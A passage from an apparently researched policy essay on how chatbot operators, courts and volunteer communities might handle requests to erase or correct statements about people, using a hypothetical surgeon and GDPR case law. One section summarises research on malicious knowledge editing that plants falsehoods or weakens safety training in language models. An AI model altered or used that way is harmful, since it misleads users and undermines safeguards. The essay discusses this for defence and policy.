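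The rule handles two of the three problems reasonably well. It would help the children's doctor, whose clean record makes the mistake obvious, and would do little for an abuser who sends assertions without evidence. It is weakest against the surgeon who withholds a page, because what she sends may look sufficient and the operator has no duty to ask anyone what is missing.

### When the chatbot invented the claim

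The Court's reasoning depends on the position of a search engine, which links to pages other people wrote. Its operator is responsible for the link, not the article, and may know nothing about how the publisher got the story. A chatbot that fetches and summarises a newspaper report is in a similar position, so the same rule suits it fairly well.

Requiring the requester to prove a claim false works much less well when a model has made the claim up. When ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his sons, there was no publisher to sue and no article whose sources he could challenge. He could at least show that his sons were alive. If a chatbot said a man had a reputation for bullying his colleagues, he would find it almost impossible to prove otherwise, because no official record would settle the question.

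The Court also limited the search engine's duties to what is reasonable in light of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". An AI operator has more responsibility for a sentence its model wrote than Google has for somebody else's article. It has more power to check, too, because it can find out whether the answer came from a document. The GDPR also requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it has complied with the accuracy rule.

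A better rule for these cases would be that once a person disputes a damaging statement about herself, the operator must find a source for it or stop making it. If the operator finds a source, the person must show that it is wrong, as she would with a search engine.

This rule can suppress true statements, because a model's weights don't record its sources and some of what it learned may no longer be traceable. If the only record of the surgeon's reprimand were a paper file at the medical board, she could successfully dispute a true statement. Abusers would notice this and target poorly documented facts. Still, Wikipedia has long accepted the same drawback by removing unsourced claims about living people, and the public loses less when a chatbot omits a true statement that no one can verify than when it accuses an innocent man of murder.

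### Requests that could damage the model

Someone can also use a request to harm the model itself. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people can misuse knowledge editing to plant falsehoods or biases in a language model, or to weaken its safety training. An edit can also affect unrelated subjects, and the damage can be hard to notice because the model may otherwise behave normally.

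Their main concern is people who edit a freely available model and share the altered version, not people who fill in a company's form. But an operator that edits its weights at strangers' request would still be making changes that strangers had designed, including any deletions it makes with editing methods. A reviewer would have to confirm that the requested fact was true, and someone would also have to test how the model behaved after the edit. Correcting a stored text instead of the weights is safer here too.

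### How the company, the law and the community compare

The company is probably best placed to catch organised abuse, because it sees every request and can compare them. It also asks for proof of identity, which stops most people from posing as Dr Berg. At Google's rate of about 3,400 requests a week, the invented screen would flag about 315, which a modest team could read. But identity checks do not stop reputation firms with real clients, or people who publish web pages instead of filling in forms. Outsiders also cannot measure how well the company detects abuse.

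Half-truths are a bigger problem for the company. It hears from one person, has no duty to look further, and usually tells nobody who might object. A regulator or court can demand evidence the requester left out, so it is much better at resolving a serious dispute about what happened. But the legal process is slow. The articles in *TU and RE v Google* had gone offline by June 2018, more than four years before the EU's top court ruled, and that court still left the German court to decide the case. The publisher, which knew most about where the claims came from, wasn't a party to the case.

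The evidence that a decider can spot bad requests is strongest for the community, at least for crude vandalism. Many people can see a bad edit, any of them can undo it, and anyone who suspects a campaign can search years of public history. But somebody has to look, and few people would look at an obscure surgeon's record. Volunteers who start about two formal discussions a day also could not handle 315 suspicious requests a week. Giving different users different answers would limit how many people heard a false claim, but wouldn't help anyone recognise it.

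The surgeon and the anaesthetist who blame each other for the missing consent form would be a hard case for any of these deciders. Each sends the operator a signed statement, and neither account is obviously false. Under the rule for search engines, the operator could refuse both requests and leave the chatbot's answer unchanged, even if it happened to favour one of them. Wikipedia's editors could report both accounts but not decide between them, so a medical board or a court would have to settle the dispute.

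## Who speaks for the users who did not ask

The surgeon and the anaesthetist know they have a dispute, but the former patient may never find out about hers. If the operator erases the 2014 finding, the chatbot's answer still looks complete, so neither the patient nor anyone choosing a surgeon has reason to suspect that something is missing.

The requester has a form, a deadline the operator must meet, and a regulator to complain to. European law also requires operators to make requests easy. In 2020, a Stockholm court considered the case of a man who hadn't entered each web address in Google's form. Edvardsen reports in *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* that the court held Google couldn't disregard the other information he had given or restrict his rights "by designing its form".

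The burden of proof has also moved in the requester's favour. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) explain that under the EU's previous data protection law, a person who objected had to show compelling reasons. The GDPR shifted that burden to the operator. This protects individuals against a large company, but it also leaves the company as the only party arguing for readers, who can lose simply because the company doesn't make their case.

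### Telling the publisher

A newspaper whose report has dropped out of the chatbot's answers has its own reason to object, and its objection might help readers. Google began a similar practice for search results in July 2014, when it started telling website owners which of their pages it had delisted, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webmaster Tools Now Notifying Webmasters Of Right To Be Forgotten Removals* (2014) reports. It continued for more than eight years. Google told European regulators that the notices let it correct mistakes and that publishers' replies had led it to reinstate some results, according to Fortune (2014).

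The notices didn't name the requester, but publishers could often work out who it was. Sometimes the page mentioned only one person, and otherwise they could search for each name and see which one no longer brought up the page. Erdos (2017), a law lecturer at Cambridge, describes how some publishers responded by putting the page back online at a new address, publishing lists of their delisted pages, or running a news story about the removal. A requester who had wanted people to forget an old event then had to send Google a second request about the new story.

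Spain's regulator fined Google €150,000 in September 2016 for sending publishers notices about search removals that affected three people. The regulator argued that publishers had no legal right to appear in search results, and so no legitimate interest in hearing about a removal.

The Swedish regulator, IMY, went further in March 2020, fining Google 75 million kronor (about €7 million). Of this, 50 million was for the notices, according to Ius Laboris, and the rest was for Google's handling of two people's requests. *Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection imposes administrative fine on Google* (IMY, 2020) says that telling a site's owner "in practice puts the right to delisting out of effect", because the owner can republish the page elsewhere. IMY also objected that Google's request form warned people the company might inform the owner, which could put them off asking. It ordered Google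 to stop sending the notices unless the requester asked for one.

Google appealed, and in November 2020 the Stockholm court kept the 50 million kronor fine for the notices and cut the other part to 2 million. It noted that the notices might affect 5,690 people. Google said they helped to expose fraudulent requests, but the court found this argument hard to follow because Google sent them only after it had removed the link. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because a late notice can still lead to a correction, and Google had told regulators that this had happened. The court's stronger reason was that Google had already weighed the interests and decided for the individual, so it shouldn't then endanger the result.

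A second court reduced the total to 50 million kronor in 2021, and Sweden's top administrative court ended the case in December 2022, as MLex's *Google’s Swedish GDPR fine becomes final after appeal fails at top court* (2022) reports. Google then applied the ruling worldwide. By February 2024, Google was telling publishers that a removal had taken place but not which page it concerned, which left them little they could do with the notice, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024). The European regulators' checklist, EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), says that, as a general rule, search engines needn't contact the source.

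European regulators' 2014 guidelines allow a search engine to contact a publisher before deciding a particularly difficult case, as long as the search engine protects the requester. Erdos thinks publishers have a legitimate interest in contesting unfair removals, because freedom of expression includes the freedom to impart information. He suggests that the publisher should first sign a contract not to reveal who made the request.

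Asking the source beforehand would also address the Swedish court's complaint about timing. For Dr Berg, the best source to ask would be the medical board, which already knows about the reprimand and wouldn't write a news story about it. The board could supply the page of its decision that she had left out. An operator can't ask the source if the sentence comes from the model's weights and nobody can trace where the model learned it.

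### What a public log could reveal

Publishing every removal would let outsiders look for patterns that no single publisher could see. Community Notes, which lets volunteers add corrections to posts on X, publishes all its notes and ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) used four years of this data in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* and found that one account had written 33,186 notes. Most warned about cryptocurrency scams, and all of them linked only to the website of one antivirus product. The researchers couldn't tell whether the account was automated, but they wouldn't have known to ask without the published data. A similar log of erasure requests might reveal that one reputation firm had sent hundreds of them, or that an operator was unusually willing to grant requests from politicians.

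Erasures are harder to publish than notes, because even a partial entry can identify the requester. Google has sent other kinds of legal demands to Lumen, a public database in the United States, and added a line to the results page saying how many links it had removed and where to read more. Erdos reports that, because of earlier claims, such lines appeared on searches for the names of two people in the Spanish case, so anyone who looked them up learned that they had something to hide.

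For delisting, Google chose a vaguer notice: "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe." This protects the requester, but readers can't tell whether the missing page concerned an old telephone number or a surgeon's disciplinary record.

Leaving out the name isn't always enough, either. Anyone with access to the board's register could identify Dr Berg from an entry that read "surgeon, operated without proper consent, reprimanded in 2014". In *Disclosure, Exposure and the ʻRight to be Forgottenʼ after Google Spain*, Erdos (2020) therefore proposes that search engines give researchers access under strict safeguards instead of informing the public about individual removals. An operator could also publish totals by type of information, reason and outcome. Researchers might then discover that the operator was removing too many surgeons' records, though probably long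 after the patients had chosen their surgeons.

### Who may appeal

The EDPB's guidelines mention a rise in complaints to regulators about search engines' refusals, but no complaints from readers about removals. Readers have no obvious way to make one. The rights to correction, erasure and restriction don't help the former patient, because the data is about someone else. They also don't help the children's doctor if a filter on the name "Dr Berg" removes her from the chatbot's answers, since none of them entitles her to be mentioned.

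The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets certified bodies review platforms' moderation decisions outside court. These bodies hear complaints from the people a decision is addressed to, such as the author of a deleted post or someone whose report the platform rejected, but their rulings aren't binding. If the former patient posted the board's finding on a social network and the network deleted it, she could complain to one of these bodies. She probably couldn't if a chatbot stopped mentioning the finding, because the law defines platforms as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. That definition doesn't fit a chatbot writing a private answer well, and she is not the author of that answer.

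Letting readers appeal would therefore take a change in the law, and they would still have to find out about the removal. A simpler option is for someone to argue the readers' side before the operator decides a difficult case. This person could work under a duty of confidentiality and take a doubtful removal to the regulator, just as a requester can take a refusal there. The cost would be manageable if operators used the procedure for cases like Dr Berg's and not for requests to remove old telephone numbers.

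### Agreement between people who usually disagree

An operator could also ask some of its users directly. A majority vote would favour whichever side had more supporters, and Wikipedia's open discussions favour people who have time to take part. In X's Community Notes, volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

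The system treats a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then tries to explain each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the average level of all ratings.
- iᵤ measures how generous this rater usually is.
- iₙ is the note's own helpfulness, whoever is rating it.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the program works out from past ratings.
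- fₙ is the note's slant. Multiplied by the viewpoint, it accounts for support that comes from one side only.

Whether X publishes the note depends on iₙ, which needs to reach about 0.4, according to Indicator.

Suppose a chatbot's operator uses this method to choose between two versions of a sentence about Dr Berg, and ten users rate them. Eight of the users usually side with patients (viewpoint +1) and two with doctors (viewpoint −1). All ten are equally generous raters, and μ is 0.3.

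| Proposed sentence | Patients' side, average | Doctors' side, average | Average of all ten | Helpfulness (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr Berg operated without proper consent." | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "The board reprimanded Dr Berg in 2014. No complaint has followed." | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The first sentence fails even though it has the higher average. Its slant is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the patients' side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the doctors'. The slant accounts for the whole difference between the groups and leaves a helpfulness of only 0.2. The second sentence has no slant, so it passes. Neither result would change if 80 more raters sided with patients and rated the sentences as the first eight did.

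The real program estimates all these numbers together from millions of ratings and applies further checks. One check holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one political side, even if most raters liked them (Purnell, 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes*).

An operator couldn't simply borrow X's raters, though. X infers their viewpoints from how they rate posts on a network where politics is the most common subject of notes. Someone's politics may have little to do with whether they think a twelve-year-old reprimand still matters. If so, the slant would be close to zero, and the result would be close to a plain vote.

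### How quickly and how often it works

Critics of Community Notes complain most about delay. Research cited in *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) found a median of 18.1 hours from a post to a visible note, while posts get half of their reposts in 6.25 hours on average. The research organisation ISD (2025) found a median of more than 15 hours. For health claims, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict.

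This is slow for a viral rumour, but it would be very fast for an erasure request, for which the law allows a month. Coverage is a bigger problem. Mohammadi and colleagues found that over the first four years, only 8.3% of notes appeared under a post and 87.7% never received a verdict. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, more than any other post, and X has displayed none of them.

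Too few ratings are only part of the reason some notes have no verdict. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for the company that runs X, explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X can display it. Among notes without a verdict in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, so nearly half had enough ratings and still no agreement.

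X's volunteers could in theory handle as many cases as Google does. Purnell's data contain 35.5 million ratings over about seven months, or roughly 1.2 million a week. Ten ratings for each of Google's 3,400 weekly requests would total 34,000, less than 3% of that weekly volume. The average note received about 84 ratings, and giving each request that many would take nearly a quarter of the volume. But volunteers mostly rate notes on posts that many people have seen. Nobody would rate an obscure surgeon's request unless the operator assigned cases to randomly chosen users, perhaps for pay.

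With AI writing some of the notes, X displays more notes for each rating volunteers give. Since September 2025, X has let outside programs propose notes, while people still do all the rating. Purnell found that by March 2026 X had displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones, and that each displayed note took 304 ratings if AI wrote it and 908 if a person did. By June, the company's own AI writer was producing 52% of displayed notes and using 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year. For a chatbot, AI could likewise draft several fair wordings of a disputed sentence and let users choose between them.

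AI may also be drawing people away. Indicator reported that requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X let users ask the chatbot Grok about a post instead, though the research doesn't prove that Grok was the cause.

Verdicts can also change. In data from 2022 to 2024, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in. This is a minor nuisance under a post, but if a chatbot's operator followed the ratings as closely, the surgeon's reprimand could vanish from everyone's answers one week and return the next. Mohammadi and colleagues describe simulations suggesting that even a small share of biased raters can keep a helpful note from appearing, so the surgeon's friends wouldn't need a majority to keep the reprimand out.

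### Letting the public write the rules

Volunteer raters already influence the notes that X's AI writes. One of the models behind it learned from their past ratings, and another program deletes the AI's notes when early ratings look bad. But the volunteers rate individual notes, and nobody has asked them what rules the model should follow.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the country's adults, how a chatbot should behave. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across opinion groups, much as Community Notes does, and Anthropic trained a small model to follow them. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's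 own principles and was about as good at language and mathematics.

The experiment shows that a company can turn public votes into a working model, but the results are less encouraging for a case like Dr Berg's. Participants divided over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so the organisers left that question out of the rules. Participants readily agreed on general virtues such as balance and objectivity, but both Dr Berg and her former patient could claim to want those.

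### Should strangers vote on a surgeon's past?

Many defenders of data protection would reject any vote on Dr Berg's request. Rights are meant to protect people whose interests the majority would rather ignore, and most people are potential patients rather than surgeons. She would also have to tell the raters about 2014, as she would Wikipedia's editors. Requiring agreement across viewpoints would not protect her, because it only protects minorities large enough for the program to detect.

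This objection is convincing for individual decisions about people, which covers three of the four kinds of conflict. It applies most directly to the surgeon and her former patient, but also to the surgeon and the anaesthetist and to the two doctors called Berg. A vote would have a further defect in those last two cases, because who lost the consent form and which doctor the board reprimanded are matters of evidence, however many people believe the wrong answer.

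The objection is much weaker against a vote on a general rule. A sample of users who hadn't heard of Dr Berg could decide how many years a chatbot should keep mentioning the reprimand of a surgeon who still operates. The former patient could take part, and so could surgeons, whom the organisers could count as a separate group so that patients didn't outvote them. A regulator or court could still overrule a result that gave too little weight to privacy. Readers would have a say before anyone made a request, when nobody's reputation was at stake.

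The objection doesn't apply to the dispute over the valley, which involves no private person's claim, so users from both countries could vote on the chatbot's wording. They might all accept a sentence saying that both countries claim the valley. If they accepted no wording, X's solution of displaying no note wouldn't work, because the chatbot would still have to answer people who asked where the border was.

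## Whether a decision reaches every copy and can be undone

Even if surgeons and patients agreed on a rule for old reprimands, it would affect only the models whose operators applied it. Companies copy models, adapt them and pass them on, and any copy may still produce the 2014 finding. A decision can also be wrong, for instance if the surgeon left out the page of the board's decision that contains the finding against her, and somebody then has to restore what the operator removed. The more thoroughly operators erase a fact, the harder it is to restore.

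### From the developer to a stranger's copy

Suppose a developer trains a model that learns about the reprimand from an old newspaper article. Another company hosts the model and runs the chatbot that Dr Berg's patients use. A patient advice service downloads the weights, fine-tunes them (trains them further on its own material), and publishes the result.

If Dr Berg complains to the host and it adds a filter, only the host's users stop seeing the finding. If she complains to the developer and it retrains the model without the article, the host's chatbot changes only when the host installs the new version. The advice service would have to repeat its own training on the new version, because it built its copy on the old weights.

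Grasshoff and colleagues call such copies "models in the dark", after a Persian expression for unseen contributors. Companies in these chains typically don't know anyone more than one step away. Dr Berg knows even less, because she sees only a chatbot and can't tell which models went into it, so she may well send her request to a company whose decision changes very little.

Many of these copies are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It hosted about two million models by September 2025, according to CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*. People make new models from old ones by fine-tuning them, storing the weights less precisely to save memory, attaching a small add-on, or merging several models. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025) explains that personal data can pass from a model to its successor and on to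 the next.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped the site and found 146 documented descendants of a single IBM model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps from the original. That fairly small share leaves out copies that companies keep private. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), worried about Chinese influence, investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. It warns that a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A surgeon trying to find every copy of a statement about her would have the same difficulty.

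### Whom the operator must tell

The GDPR treats an operator differently depending on how it lets other people use its model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| How others get the model | If the operator grants an erasure | If the operator grants a correction |
|---|---|---|
| They use it as a hosted service | It updates its own model | It updates its own model |
| It gives the weights to known recipients | It must also tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) | The same duty applies |
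| It publishes the weights for anyone to download | It must take reasonable steps to tell others who hold the data, given the available technology and the cost (Article 17(2)) | No comparable duty exists |

Article 19, *Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data*, also lets the requester ask who the recipients are. If the developer had licensed its model to five hospitals, Dr Berg could get their names and check whether they had acted.

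The duty is much weaker for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. People have downloaded Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, more than a billion times. Many of those must be repeat downloads, but even a small fraction of a billion is too many people to contact. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform them all.

It is odd that no such duty exists for corrections, because a false statement in a published model can do at least as much harm as a true one. Someone in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position could partly avoid the gap by asking for the false murder story to be erased as well as corrected. The surgeon can't do that if she wants the chatbot to add that nobody has complained since 2014, so the law does the least to carry her request to other copies, even though it is the mildest.

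### A deletion that came back

Copies held by a company that supplies the data can also undo a decision. The CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-129/21* (2022) describes a man who asked Proximus, a Belgian publisher of telephone directories, to leave out his contact details. Proximus did so. His telephone company, Telenet, then sent Proximus a routine update that didn't mark his details as confidential, and Proximus's system automatically published them again. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus €20,000.

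The Court held that a company in this position must inform the companies it got the data from and those it gave the data to, and must take reasonable steps to inform search engines. According to datenrecht.ch, a site about data law, the companies it informs must then pass the notice on to their own recipients.

A chatbot's host could easily repeat Proximus's mistake. If the host corrected its own copy of the weights but later installed the developer's next version, trained on the same old article, the finding would return. Telling the developer is therefore as important as telling companies further down the supply chain.

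Even with a duty to pass notices on, a smaller share of companies would receive them at each further step. If each company passed a notice on 80% of the time, the notice would reach 80% of the direct recipients, 64% of the companies two steps away (0.8 × 0.8) and 51% of those three steps away.

The Court also held that when several companies rely on the same consent, a person needs to contact only one of them to withdraw it. But chatbot operators never relied on Dr Berg's consent, so she would probably have to contact each one separately.

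### Retraining and new versions

CNIL advises that an operator can retrain periodically and use a filter if the next retraining would miss the GDPR's deadline of one month, or three with the extension. CNIL also wants the developer to supply the new version to everyone who uses the model, if necessary under a contract that limits them to a regularly updated version. It says the developer should encourage people with older versions to delete or replace them, and announce updates publicly so that requesters can see how far it has complied.

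A contract works well when the developer knows its customers. A hospital that kept using the old model would be breaking an agreement with a company that could end its access. But if anyone can download the model, the developer may never learn who has ignored the terms. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does. However, sending everyone a new model of many gigabytes would take a lot of bandwidth, and the developer of an open-weight model has little power to make anyone install the update.

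Companies apparently do less than CNIL recommends. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes that companies usually delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. Kota defends this practice because one person's influence on a model is already spread across billions of numbers, and because a company can prove that it excluded someone but can't yet prove that a model has unlearned that person's data. No regulator has tested the practice in an enforcement case.

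The defence applies only if the training was lawful and tests show that the model isn't reproducing personal data, and Dr Berg's case may not meet those conditions. If the chatbot produces the finding from its weights whenever someone types her name, the model has memorised it, and Kota accepts that the company should then reconsider a planned retraining. But excluding the finding from future training would not change copies people had already downloaded.

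CNIL's Genmod tool makes some of those copies easier to find. A user can start from a model that has memorised someone's data and list the published models descended from it. CNIL's *AI* (2026) reports that searching the whole family takes about twenty seconds on average, and that the tool can now update its map of models weekly from Hugging Face's public data. It can't show copies whose makers hide their origin, and a descendant it finds may no longer contain the data. Still, the tool's speed makes it hard for a developer to argue that finding published descendants takes disproportionate effort.

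Releasing a new version could also put at risk the person it is meant to protect. Grasshoff and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered removed data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. That research used simple models, and the attack may be much harder on a chatbot. Still, when a developer updates an open-weight model, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two.

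### Undoing a wrong decision

A wrong decision on Wikipedia usually does little harm, because the old text is still in the page history and any editor can restore it. Filters and blocked pages are nearly as easy to reverse. If the medical board sent the host the page the surgeon had left out, the host could delete its rule that afternoon.

Retraining is much harder to reverse. An operator that has kept the old weights can go back to them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update, but this also undoes every other change made in the retraining. Handling requests in batches makes retraining affordable, but if one request in a batch of a thousand proved unjustified, returning to the old weights would undo the other 999 too. To reverse only that one, the operator would have to edit the finding back in or wait for the next round of retraining.

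SoLA, a method from Luo and colleagues, avoids this by never changing the model's original weights. It gives each edit its own module and a key that matches it to questions. SoLA freezes both after the edit, so later edits can't alter them. To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key, and the model answers from its original weights again.

Luo and colleagues tested this on five questions that the original model had answered wrongly. For example, it answered "Hydra" when asked which constellation contains the star Nu Cancri. After an edit it answered "Cancer", and deleting the key restored "Hydra". Deleting the keys for three other edits also restored the original answers. The researchers left the fifth edit in place, and the model still answered that Alan Rickman had acted in the film *Blow Dry*.

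Five questions illustrate the method but are far too few to show how reliable it is. In a larger question-answering test with a small model, SoLA scored 0.73 out of 1 on the edited questions, so the new answers didn't always appear even with the keys in place. The design is still attractive for corrections because the operator can reverse one person's edit without changing anyone else's.

An ordinary edit to the weights can also be reversible, even if nobody designed it to be. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made single edits to four models, then tried to recover the original answers without the original weights. An edit makes the new answer unusually prominent in one block of weights. The researchers split that block into patterns, ranked them by strength, and removed the strongest few. At best, this restored the original answer in 62.9% of cases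 for Qwen2.5, 80.0% for both Llama 3 and GPT-J, and 94.5% for GPT2-XL. They checked only the first word or part of a word in each answer, so the full answers may have matched less often.

The method was developed to repair maliciously edited models, and it would also help an operator that had made a mistake and lost its old weights. But it works against a person who wanted a fact erased. If a developer edited the surgeon's reprimand out of an open-weight model and published the result, a stranger might be able to reverse the edit and read about the reprimand.

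### Whether an operator can erase a fact and still restore it

An operator that can restore the finding from its own files hasn't erased it in the strict sense. SoLA leaves the old fact in the weights and covers it with a new answer, much as a filter does. That is fine for a correction about the valley or Nu Cancri, but it isn't the erasure the surgeon asked for. If a developer published a model with its SoLA edits, anyone who downloaded it could delete the surgeon's key.

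Wikipedia has a milder version of the same problem, because readers can still find deleted text in a page's history unless someone hides that part of it.

However, an operator rarely needs its own copy of a fact to restore it. The medical board keeps the record of the 2014 hearing, and the newspaper keeps its article. The operator could keep a short confidential note of the request, the reason for the decision and where the source is, then fetch the finding again if the decision proved wrong. The note would contain some information about the surgeon, but European regulators already expect something similar for backups. The European Data Protection Board accepts that altering a backup isn't always wise, and in those cases it wants organisations to record erasure requests and reapply them if they restore an old copy. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about how organisations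 handled this, and many organisations had no procedure for it.

A waiting period would help with mistakes that are discovered quickly. One organisation in the Board's survey moves data due for deletion to a separate system that employees can't reach, and erases it permanently a month later. A chatbot's operator could do the same with a disputed finding, keeping it out of every answer during that month. But the delay helps only if someone who might object knows about the decision, and at present nobody has to tell the former patient or the board.

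The reversal of a decision also has to reach everyone who was told of the original. If the developer told five hospitals to erase the finding and then discovered that this was a mistake, it would need to tell them so. Articles 17 and 19 require operators to pass on an erasure, but not to report that it was a mistake, so some of the hospitals might leave the finding out permanently.

### Models without a single operator

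The case for letting the company decide is strongest for a hosted service, where one change reaches every user and the company can reverse it. Most of that case no longer holds once the company publishes the model's weights. Google could remove Gemma from AI Studio when Senator Blackburn complained, but it couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded. Each host of an open-weight model decides for its own copy, so Dr Berg could win against one host and lose against another on the same facts.

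The law handles this better because it can impose the same duties on every host. A regulator still has to find the hosts, and it makes sense to start with the few services that most people use. *Google Spain* took a similar approach, leaving the newspaper's pages online but imposing duties on the search engine that led people to them. That would probably be enough for the surgeon, since hardly any of her patients will run a model on their own computers. It would help Holmen less, because a single neighbour who read that he had killed his sons could do him serious harm.

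A community of editors can't make any host obey it, but it could maintain a public file of corrections, with sources and a full history, that any chatbot could check before answering. One edit would correct the answers of every chatbot that used the file, and another would reverse the correction, without any retraining. This would suit the dispute over the valley well. It wouldn't work for erasure, because a public list of facts that chatbots should leave out would reveal them to everyone.

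Open-weight models also give different users different answers without anyone having decided that they should, because a host that dislikes a ruling about the valley can keep running an older copy. The former patient benefits slightly from this, since she could find a model that still mentions the reprimand after the large chatbots had dropped it. But she already knows about the reprimand, and people choosing a surgeon would have no reason to look for an older model.
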